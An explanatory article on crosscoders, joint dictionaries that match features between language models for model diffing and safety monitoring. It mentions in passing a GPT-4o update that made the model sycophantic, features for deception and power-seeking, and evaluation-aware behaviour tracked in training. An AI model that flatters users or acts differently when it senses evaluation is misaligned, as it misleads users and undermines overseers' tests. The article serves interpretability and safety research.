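# Crosscoders and joint dictionaries for matching features between language models

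## What a joint dictionary is and what it is for

A joint dictionary is a single list of features that researchers fit to the internal activity of two or more neural networks at once, so that each feature has its own direction in every network. Researchers can then check which features two language models share and which belong to only one of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the best-known kind, the crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), crosscoders are now the standard tool for model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two models to find what differs.

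### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as connected by a residual stream, which at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

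An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Its individual numbers mean little, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would not change the model's behavior. A transformer's neurons do form preferred axes, but they are not much easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

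### Features as directions, and superposition

The working assumption behind dictionaries is that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". If two features have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The activation must be linear in the strengths, but the strengths can be any function of the text.

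A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model could plausibly use many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles, which is called superposition. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. But if each feature is rarely active, any two are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small errors.

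In their first demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, the network began to store the others too, with some overlap. A purely linear network never did this. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and that caution still applies to the work that builds on it.

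### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a model does pack its features this way, researchers can't read them off the axes and have to search for their directions. That means recovering a long vector (the strengths of all the features) from a short one (the activation). This is impossible in general, and possible here only because nearly all the strengths are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this task as sparse dictionary learning, a problem much older than language models.

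The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer that researchers train on the activations of one layer of one model. Bricken and colleagues preferred this fairly weak method partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot use.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard recipe. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$:

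$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero, so it does the selecting: a feature whose score falls below the threshold that $b_i$ sets drops out altogether. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the surviving features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, the decoder vectors, plus a constant $\mathbf{b}$:

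$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active feature, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty also multiplies each feature's strength by $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, the length of its decoder vector. Without this factor, training could halve every strength and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activation. In a dictionary for two models, the lengths of the decoder vectors also serve as the evidence for which model a feature belongs to.

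Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active. Some features closely matched a single concept. The strongest activations of one were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and nearby tourist sights. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could be unexplained, and comparing models by their features would miss that part. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

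### The matching problem

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two models represent flattery in the same way. If the models have different widths, one activation might have 2,000 numbers and the other 4,000, so the researcher can't subtract one from the other. Equal widths do not help much. For example, one model might represent flattery along the direction (1, 0) in a two-dimensional part of its residual stream. If the researcher copies the model, rotates that part by a quarter turn, and adjusts the matrices to match, the copy's flattery direction is (0, 1). The two models give identical answers to every prompt, yet the similarity between their flattery directions is zero.

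This difficulty mostly doesn't arise between a model and its finetuned version, because finetuning continues training from the model's existing weights. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely transferred to its finetuned variants. Two models that different companies trained from scratch don't share starting weights.

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model doesn't match the features of one model to those of the other. Feature 4,012 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 4,012 in the other, so researchers have to pair features afterwards, for instance by checking which ones fire on the same passages. Randomness in training makes this harder, because two runs can split the same activations into different features. Lindsey and colleagues had the same problem between the layers of a single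 model, and they chose to "bake in" the grouping during training.

A joint dictionary describes several models' activations with one shared set of features. In a crosscoder, each feature has one strength per token, common to all the models, and a separate decoder vector for each model. The crosscoder is trained to rebuild every model's activation from that single set of strengths. Feature 4,012, for example, might have a 2,000-number direction in one model and a 4,000-number direction in the other. The two directions count as the same feature because they switch on together, on the same text, so nobody needs to compare them. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model and used a stricter criterion, that a feature must keep the same direction in every layer. That criterion can't be applied between models of different widths, so the claim that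 two directions are the same feature rests entirely on their switching on together.

### Reviewing a new model by its differences

People mainly want joint dictionaries to reduce the work of safety reviews. Developers test each new model with evaluations, which cover the problems their writers thought of. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) borrows an alternative from software, where a programmer reviews only the lines that changed since the last trusted version. If most of a new model's features also exist in an older, well-studied one, a reviewer could concentrate on the few that don't.

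Jiralerspong and Bricken use GPT-4o as an illustration. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model overly sycophantic, too ready to flatter users and agree with them. They write that model diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the change before release, but they don't present this as a result. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post for a wider audience, the same two researchers again describe this as a possibility and add that they had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

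GPT-4o may also have represented sycophancy before the update, since Templeton and colleagues had found related features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model of the same generation, about a year earlier. If the update mainly made an existing feature fire more often, a list of features found only in the new version would not include it, and the reviewer would also have to compare how often the shared features fire. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar distinction. Applying the base model's dictionary to the finetuned model can show old abstractions appearing in new contexts, while a crosscoder describes the difference in terms of abstractions that only one model has. They suspect that the crosscoder suits cases where finetuning used a larger share of the compute.

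A single comparison can find thousands of features that appear in only one model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of them don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They present the method as a first screen, after which someone has to check each candidate by intervening on the model.

### Following one safety indicator across models

The other hope is to use features to monitor models. Besides sycophancy, Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, security holes in code and the production of biological weapons. They warned against reading much into the existence of these features, since knowing about lies is different from lying. But if a team showed that one of these features was a useful warning sign, it could watch for that feature while the model runs, as Bricken and colleagues had suggested for features in general.

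In the next model, the old direction may have the wrong number of components, and even if it fits, it points somewhere arbitrary in the new space. The team would have to find and validate the indicator again from the beginning. A joint dictionary could shorten this work, because the entry that holds the old direction also holds its counterpart in the new model. The team would still have to test whether the counterpart is as good an indicator as the original. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how behaviours connected with awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

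### From comparing whole networks to comparing features

Researchers were comparing neural networks long before they had dictionaries. In the earliest attempt that Lindsey and colleagues know of, Laakso and Cottrell replaced each network's representation with a table of distances between data points, which does not depend on the choice of axes. From 2015, others tested how similar two networks were by model stitching, which feeds the activations of one network into the middle of the other through a translation layer. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues proposed SVCCA, a similarity measure that stays the same when one representation undergoes a linear transformation. These methods compare entire representations, so a researcher could use them to find that two networks are 80% alike without learning what the remaining 20% consists of.

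Finer-grained comparison began with neurons. Li and colleagues looked for neurons that behave alike in different networks, and Chris Olah and colleagues found units that detect curves in one vision model after another. If different networks keep learning the same parts, it makes sense to ask which parts are new. Lindsey and colleagues trace the proposal to use model diffing as a safety tool to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Olah was on that team and co-wrote the crosscoder note, so this is partly a first-hand account. The 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the aim as finding a systematic way to tell how models differ in terms of high-level concepts, and suggests using it to follow a single model through training.

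Lindsey and colleagues designed crosscoders for features that spread over several layers of one model, then saw that the same construction works across models. They asked readers to treat their October 2024 note like results shared at a lab meeting. When they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the features fell into three groups, one shared and one specific to each model, but most of the model-specific features were not immediately interpretable. For more than a year, published applications compared only base models with their finetuned versions, until Jiralerspong and Bricken applied crosscoders to models with different architectures.

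### When to believe the labels

A joint dictionary labels each feature as either shared by both models or specific to one, and everything above depends on those labels being right. Training matches features between the models while minimizing a loss that rewards good reconstruction with few features, but the loss has no term for matching them correctly. Errors have turned up in both directions. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids the L1 penalty because its side effects can make shared features look specific to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models (these send each token through only some of their parts), suggests that the standard training objective overestimates what the models share when their activations differ substantially. Anthropic likens this second error to a bilingual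 dictionary that forces the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, into "disorientation" and so hides a new word from an editor looking for new words.

Even when a feature is correctly identified as exclusive to one model, the other model can still have learned the same concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and not in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They claim that Llama's activation space has no direct linear counterpart to that direction, and they stress that Llama may still have learned the concept well.

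The central question is when to trust a joint dictionary's label of "the same in both" or "only in this model." Mislabeling a shared feature as "only in this model" wastes a few hours of a reviewer's time. Mislabeling a new feature as "the same in both" is worse, because no one reviews the feature, and a team that relies on the label to reuse a warning sign in the next model may monitor the wrong direction.

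## Lining up the text, layers and scales of two models

A crosscoder trains on pairs of activations, one from each model, that should represent the same piece of text. Training doesn't check that they do, so a badly matched pair looks like a difference between the models. Before training, researchers choose which tokens to pair, how to scale the activations, which layers to compare and how to format the text, and each choice can introduce differences that aren't in the models.

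### Pairing the tokens

A base model and its finetuned version normally share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the fiftieth token of a passage is the same in both. Models from different families usually cut text differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the example of "1989", which may be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in another, after which token positions in the two sequences no longer match.

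Their algorithm therefore matches text and ignores positions. It keeps a pointer in each model's token sequence and repeats these steps:

1. Move each pointer past tokens without content, such as whitespace and special tokens (for instance, the markers that open a chat turn).
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the two texts are the same, save the two activations as a pair and move both pointers forward by one.
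3. If the texts differ, start a window at each pointer and keep adding the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, until the two match.
4. Save the activations of the last token in each window as a pair, and move both pointers past their windows.
5. If the windows reach the end of the passage without matching, stop and keep the pairs saved so far.

Step 2 compares "1989" with "198" and finds no match. The second window has the shorter text, so it grows to "198" plus "9", which matches. The algorithm then pairs the activation at "1989" with the activation at "9" and discards the one at "198".

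The algorithm greedily accepts the first match it finds, even in the middle of a word or number. For example, Qwen3 has a separate token for each digit. If the other model splits "1989" into "198" and "9", the algorithm would close the windows after "198" and save one pair there and another at the final "9".

*SharedSAE*, which trains one dictionary on four base models of roughly a billion parameters each, generalizes the procedure to any number of models. The algorithm repeatedly extends the window with the shortest text until every window holds the same text. If a window would grow past 16 tokens, the algorithm drops the rest of that chunk of text and starts on the next. It also records where each pair falls in the source text, so researchers can line up a model they add later with the existing pairs.

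### What the last token represents

In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token of a window can reflect the whole window. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that they use that token "with the hope" that it captures the meaning of the rest.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a representation of the whole word emerges at the word's last token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied when this works and when it fails. They took English words that a model's tokenizer stores as one token, forced each into two pieces, and compared the activation at the second piece with the activation for the intact word. Across twelve models, the assembly of words was concentrated in the first 6–30% of the layers, so a crosscoder that reads the middle layer sees activations from after most of this assembly.

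A model sometimes fails to assemble a split word from its pieces. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicted much the same next words as for the intact word, such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. They ranked all the split words by how close the activation was to that of the intact word. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the top fifth and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth.

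If one model splits "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" and the other splits it into "advance" and "d", the algorithm would pair the activation at "vanced" with the activation at "d" and treat them as correctly matched. The first activation would represent "advanced", but the second might represent only the letter "d". The crosscoder could then learn a feature for this mismatch that seems to belong to one model.

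In *SharedSAE*, 93% of the 4 million windows were a single token in all four models, so this problem can't affect most of the data. Real tokenizers also keep common words like "advanced" whole, so the forced splits probably overstate the problem in the remaining 7%. Still, counts of alignment failures don't include these bad pairs.

### Where the alignment breaks off

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran their algorithm on 1,000 texts from their training mix, which is half web pages and half chat. It stopped partway through 8 texts for the pair Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and 9 for the pair GPT-OSS-20B (from OpenAI) and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In each case, 7 were chat texts. Most contained special characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji and the lines used to draw boxes in code output. A few were in Korean or Chinese.

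*SharedSAE* lost less, as only 9 of its 11,504 chunks broke off, but it used only English educational web pages and no chat. Seven of the breaks came from phrases in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao. Some tokenizers split a single character of these scripts into several tokens, and an incomplete character can't match anything in the other models' text, so a run of them exceeds the 16-token limit. The other two breaks came from 17-digit reference numbers, which take 17 tokens in a model that uses one token per digit.

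Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that failures this rare don't prevent the discovery of safety-critical features, first because the same features also occur in similar text that did align. This is plausible for most concepts, and the loss is small, since the algorithm keeps all the pairs from before the break. They also argue that 100 million pairs provide enough examples. This reason is weaker, because a larger sample would lose the same kinds of text. A feature that fires mainly on emoji or Korean chat would be at a disadvantage however large the sample.

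They also point out that they found meaningful features, such as one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. But this doesn't show which features they missed. To find out, someone would have to fix the text alignment, train again and compare the results. I expect the difference would be small, and mismatched last tokens seem a more likely source of error than missing text.

### Scaling the activations

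A crosscoder's training loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors of both models. If one model's activation vectors are ten times as long as the other's, the same percentage error adds 100 times as much to the loss. Training would then use nearly all the features to reconstruct the longer activations.

To prevent this, Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply all of a model's activations by one constant, chosen so that their median length is

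$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the widths of the two models. This gives 64 for two models of width 4,096, and about 59 for GPT-OSS-20B (2,880) and the DeepSeek model (4,096).

Scale also affects which features look exclusive to one model. The usual test divides the length of a feature's decoder vector in one model by the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors in both, so an evenly shared feature scores 0.5. If one model's activations were ten times as long, a feature that both models used equally could have decoder vectors of lengths 10 and 1. It would score 0.91, above the 0.8 threshold that Jiralerspong and Bricken use for exclusive features in their tests on synthetic data.

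*SharedSAE* measures how much one model can dominate a shared dictionary. The typical activation norms of its four models differ by three orders of magnitude. For each token, the dictionary keeps a fixed number of features, those with the highest total score across the four models' encoders. With raw scores, Gemma 3 contributed 93% of the total and Qwen3 contributed 7%, so Gemma's scores in effect determined which features were kept for all four models. Scaling each model's activations to a similar size still left uneven shares, from 7% for Gemma to 40% for Llama. Normalizing the scores themselves gave each model about 25%.

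Using the raw scores did modest harm. The shared dictionary explained Gemma's activations 96% as well as a dictionary trained on Gemma alone, and the other three models' activations 90–92% as well as their own dictionaries did. But *SharedSAE* divides each model's error by the squared length of its activation, so its loss was already balanced across models. An unscaled crosscoder with an ordinary squared-error loss would probably do worse.

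Even after scaling, a few activations are much longer than the rest. In Qwen they reach ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text, and one such vector could count as much in the loss as a hundred ordinary ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude from the loss any vector longer than twice the batch median. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compares the base and chat versions of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, drops only the start-of-text marker. The first method catches outliers anywhere in a text, but if some kind of content reliably produces long activations, the crosscoder will hardly learn from it.

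Scaling can also remove a real difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that activations had larger norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, which shifted the decoder norms toward the chat model. They concluded that the chat model amplifies representations shared with the base model. Scaling both models to the same median norm hides a uniform amplification of this kind.

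### Choosing the layers

Most published comparisons pair a middle layer of one model with a middle layer of the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken used layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. Minder and colleagues used layer 13 of both versions of Gemma 2 2B because they expected the richest representations in the middle layers.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides the best support for matching layers by depth. Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and, for each text at each layer, listed the ten other texts with the most similar activations. These lists can be compared between any two models. Layers at similar relative depths tended to produce similar lists, but layers at different depths didn't, even within one model. For one text, layer 10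 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

Relative depth is only a rough guide, though. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the layers in that example are 31% and 48% of the way through. Wolfram and Schein describe the shared sequence of representations as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each architecture. A team could compute these overlaps for its own two models and pair the layers that agree most. But matching the overall arrangement of the activations doesn't guarantee that individual features match.

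If a team paired an early layer of one model with a late layer of the other, the late layer would contain features that the first model had not yet computed. The crosscoder would probably label these features as exclusive to the second model, even if the first model computes them a few layers later.

Depth can matter even when the layers correspond. In an early version of *SharedSAE*, rebuilding each model's activations from another model's feature strengths explained 65% of the variance on average at middle layers and 60% at about 85% of full depth. The researchers used the later layers for their main results, and note that they fixed the depth once and didn't tune it.

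A crosscoder can also cover many layers of each model, as a later section describes for three model sizes and ten layers. Researchers then don't have to guess which layers match, but every feature needs a decoder vector for each layer, so training takes more compute.

### Chat formatting

Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens marking where each turn starts and ends. A base model hasn't had this training, so if researchers give both models a templated conversation, some of the differences between them will come from the base model handling the format poorly.

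*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* trained its crosscoder on 400 million tokens, half of them chat. Gemma's official chat template often broke the base model, and using it for the chat model alone would have given the two models different text before each message. Both models therefore received the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" instead. The paper says this may not be principled, because some chat features may fire mostly on the template's special tokens.

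Minder and colleagues later found evidence for that suspicion. In their crosscoder for the same two models, 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on template tokens. They also ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, swapping in the chat model's activations only at template tokens. This brought the predictions as close to the chat model's normal output as adding the more chat-specific half of the exclusive features at every token, or slightly closer, though neither method matched it exactly.

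Much of the real difference between these two models appears on template tokens, but false differences are also most likely there. A feature that fires on a turn marker might be part of how the chat model refuses requests, or it might only reflect that one model was trained on the marker and the other wasn't. Either kind of feature can be labelled exclusive to one model, so researchers can test it by adding it to the model's activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

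Models from different families usually have no template in common. The alignment algorithm skips special tokens, which keeps the crudest formatting differences out of the training pairs but also leaves out the positions that mattered so much in Gemma 2 2B. If two models receive the same message in different templates, some of the difference will still carry over into the pairs, because the activations in the message depend on the tokens before it.

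### What the published runs cost

Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million pairs of activations for each pair of models, which took about 24 hours on three Nvidia H100 GPUs. Training each crosscoder, with 131,072 features, took about 24 hours on one H100. They trained five for the final experiments, for a total of about 264 GPU-hours, excluding preliminary runs. In each experiment, they also sent about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus to label and check the features, which probably cost more than the GPU time.

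*SharedSAE* used smaller models and only 4 million aligned positions. Its main run took about four hours on one GPU, and the whole project, including baselines and abandoned experiments, took roughly 260 GPU-hours. A university lab could manage this much compute. The largest model in these runs has about 20 billion parameters, and larger models would need more compute because researchers have to run both models over all the text to collect the activations.

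## How a crosscoder is trained and sorts features

Training a crosscoder on paired activations differs little from training a sparse autoencoder. A reply under *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes the method as joining the two models' activation vectors end to end and training a sparse autoencoder on the double-length vector, with "some minor additional details". One of those details, the form of the sparsity penalty, largely determines whether the crosscoder finds features that belong to only one model.

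### One strength, two directions

Take two models, A and B, and let $\mathbf{x}^A$ and $\mathbf{x}^B$ be their activations for the same piece of text. For each feature $i$, the encoder computes a single strength from both:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^A \cdot \mathbf{x}^A + \mathbf{w}_i^B \cdot \mathbf{x}^B + b_i\right)$$

For each feature, the encoder has a learned vector for each model, and it adds the two models' scores and a bias $b_i$. If model A contributes 4, model B contributes 2 and $b_i$ is −1, the feature's strength is 5. A high score from one model alone can switch the feature on. Jiralerspong and Bricken average the two scores, while Lindsey and colleagues add them. This makes no real difference because training can double the encoder's weights to compensate.

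The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths, with a separate set of decoder vectors for each model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A = \mathbf{b}^A + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B = \mathbf{b}^B + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B$$

Because $f_i$ is the same in both equations, the relative size of a feature's contributions to the two models is the same on every input. If model A represents flattery twice as strongly as model B, then $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ can be twice as long as $\mathbf{d}_i^B$. But if model A represents flattery in both reviews and emails, and model B only in reviews, a shared feature that fired on emails would add flattery to model B's rebuilt activation where there was none. The crosscoder needs another feature for the emails, with a decoder vector in model A only. An exclusive feature can therefore reflect a difference in when the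 models use a concept that both have.

The strength also depends on both activations, so anyone who wants to read it has to run both models on the same text.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the loss for two models as follows, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}^A - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^B - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right)$$

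Unlike a sparse autoencoder's loss, a crosscoder's loss has one reconstruction error for each model, and its L1 penalty uses the sum of the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the joined vector would use a different weight. Its decoder vector for feature $i$ would be $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ stacked into one, and the length of the stacked vector is $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|^2}$. For a feature of strength 1, the two penalties (before multiplying by $\lambda$) compare like this:

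| Decoder lengths in A and B | Sum of lengths | Length of stacked vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The stacked version of the penalty favors shared features. Two exclusive features, one for each model, add 2 to the penalty when both fire, while a single shared feature that replaces them adds 1.41. Training would therefore tend to merge the two. With the sum, both arrangements add 2.

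The stacked penalty also leaves small decoder vectors in the second model. Suppose a feature matters to model A but hardly at all to model B, and its decoder vector has length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. Shrinking B's vector to zero lowers the stacked penalty by only 0.005, so even a tiny improvement in reconstruction is enough to keep it. The same change lowers the summed penalty by 0.1. The summed penalty falls by the same amount per unit of length however short the vector gets, so training shrinks the vector to zero unless it really improves model B's reconstruction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that taking the norm over both models together produces no exclusive features.

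Lindsey and colleagues also chose the sum because it let them compare the crosscoder's loss with the combined loss of separate sparse autoencoders. They note that the stacked version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and may be preferable when researchers don't need the exclusive features.

A drawback of the sum is that its steady pressure on short vectors can remove one that model B uses. This creates false exclusive features, which the next section covers. Although sharing a feature doesn't lower the penalty, a shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, so a crosscoder with a limited number of features still tends to favour shared ones.

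A crosscoder over several layers or models has an encoder and a decoder for each, so training one with a given number of features takes about as much compute as training a separate sparse autoencoder of that size for every layer or model. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 18 layers of a single model. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate dictionaries because it didn't have to relearn the same feature at every layer. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the separate dictionaries to reach the same loss.

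### The BatchTopK version

Several later crosscoders drop the L1 penalty and use BatchTopK. In the version that Minder and colleagues trained, the encoder computes the strengths as before, and each feature on each token gets a score:

$$v_i = f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right)$$

For a batch of $n$ tokens, the crosscoder keeps the feature strengths with the $n \times k$ highest scores in the batch and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$ and 4,000 tokens, it keeps 400,000, so one token might use 30 features and another 250. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives dead features by training them to predict the remaining error.

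After training, a researcher may want to examine a single sentence, with no batch to rank it against. The crosscoder then uses a fixed threshold, which Minder and colleagues compute by averaging the lowest surviving score from each training batch.

In a BatchTopK crosscoder, each active feature takes one of a limited number of places, whatever its strength or the length of its decoder vectors, so nothing pushes short decoder vectors towards zero. Reconstruction also improves. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with both crosscoders using about 100 features per token, the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88% of the variance in the base model and 87% in the chat model, against 84% and 85% for the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues also tried scoring features by the length of the stacked decoder vectors instead of the sum of their separate lengths. This did not give better results,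 probably because the score is now only used to rank features.

Both versions are sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues started at 0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK, and describe this choice as crucial for convergence. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they had to start the BatchTopK vectors at 0.3 and lower $k$ from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps so that fewer features died.

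### Two formulas for the relative decoder norm

Neither version attaches a label to a feature during training. Researchers sort the features afterwards by comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors, and they do this with two different formulas. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the ratio described above, one length over the sum of both:

$$R_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

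Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the lengths by the larger one, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| - \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|, \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|\right)}\right)$$

Both formulas give 1 for a feature with a decoder vector only in model A, 0 for one only in model B, and 0.5 when the two decoder vectors have equal length. They give different values in all other cases. For a feature whose decoder vectors have length 1.0 in A and 0.5 in B, the first formula gives 1.0 / 1.5, or about 0.67, and the second gives ½ × (1 + 0.5 / 1.0), or 0.75.

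The papers use nearly the same name for both quantities, so the difference is easy to miss. Minder and colleagues credit the maximum formula to a note by Lindsey and colleagues. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) credit the sum formula to the same note.

The difference matters most near the thresholds. A value of 0.9 on the maximum formula means that the shorter vector is 20% as long as the longer one. On the sum formula, 0.9 means 11%, and a ratio of 20% gives only 0.83. The ratio of the two lengths is the easiest way to compare the published rules for exclusive features:

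| Source | Formula | Features counted as exclusive | Shorter vector as a share of the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | sum | below 0.05 or above 0.95 | under about 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | maximum | up to 0.1 or from 0.9 | up to 20% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, synthetic data | sum | above 0.8 for either model | under 25% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, Llama and Qwen | sum | the 500 most extreme for each model | roughly 13% (Llama) and 20% (Qwen) |

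The sum formula in the first row follows Jiralerspong and Bricken, who credit it to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. The shares in the last row correspond to the average relative norms of the selected features, 0.888 and 0.165. Jiralerspong and Bricken ranked the features of their standard crosscoder because even the most extreme ones still had some decoder vector in the other model. Ranking would return 500 "Llama features" even if the two models were identical, so the list needs other supporting evidence.

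Kassem and colleagues take only the top three features. They study models finetuned to acquire one narrow behaviour, such as belief in a false fact, and they expect one or two features to account for most of the change. They then steer the model with each of the three to see whether this produces the behaviour.

The range of values that counts as shared also varies. Minder and colleagues use 0.4 to 0.6, which on their formula requires the shorter vector to be at least 80% as long as the longer one. The Gemma replication uses 0.3 to 0.7, as do Lindsey and colleagues in a related experiment inside one model, where they call the choice arbitrary.

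*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets the cut-offs separately for each training run. It fits a mixture model, which treats the relative norms as coming from several overlapping groups, and uses the fit to separate features of the base model only, features of the aligned model only, and the shared features in between. This adapts to runs where the groups sit in unusual places, for instance because one model's activations are longer. But a relative norm of 0.85 might count as exclusive in one run and shared in another, so the number of exclusive features can't be compared directly between runs.

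### The first comparison: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues published the first crosscoder comparison of two models in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty and 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. If finetuning had taught the model new concepts or removed old ones, they expected some features to have a decoder vector in only one of the two models.

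The three groups of features formed obvious clusters in the relative norms, near 0, 0.5 and 1. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, just under half a percent of the dictionary. The training did not specify how many groups should form, and Lindsey and colleagues called the result remarkable.

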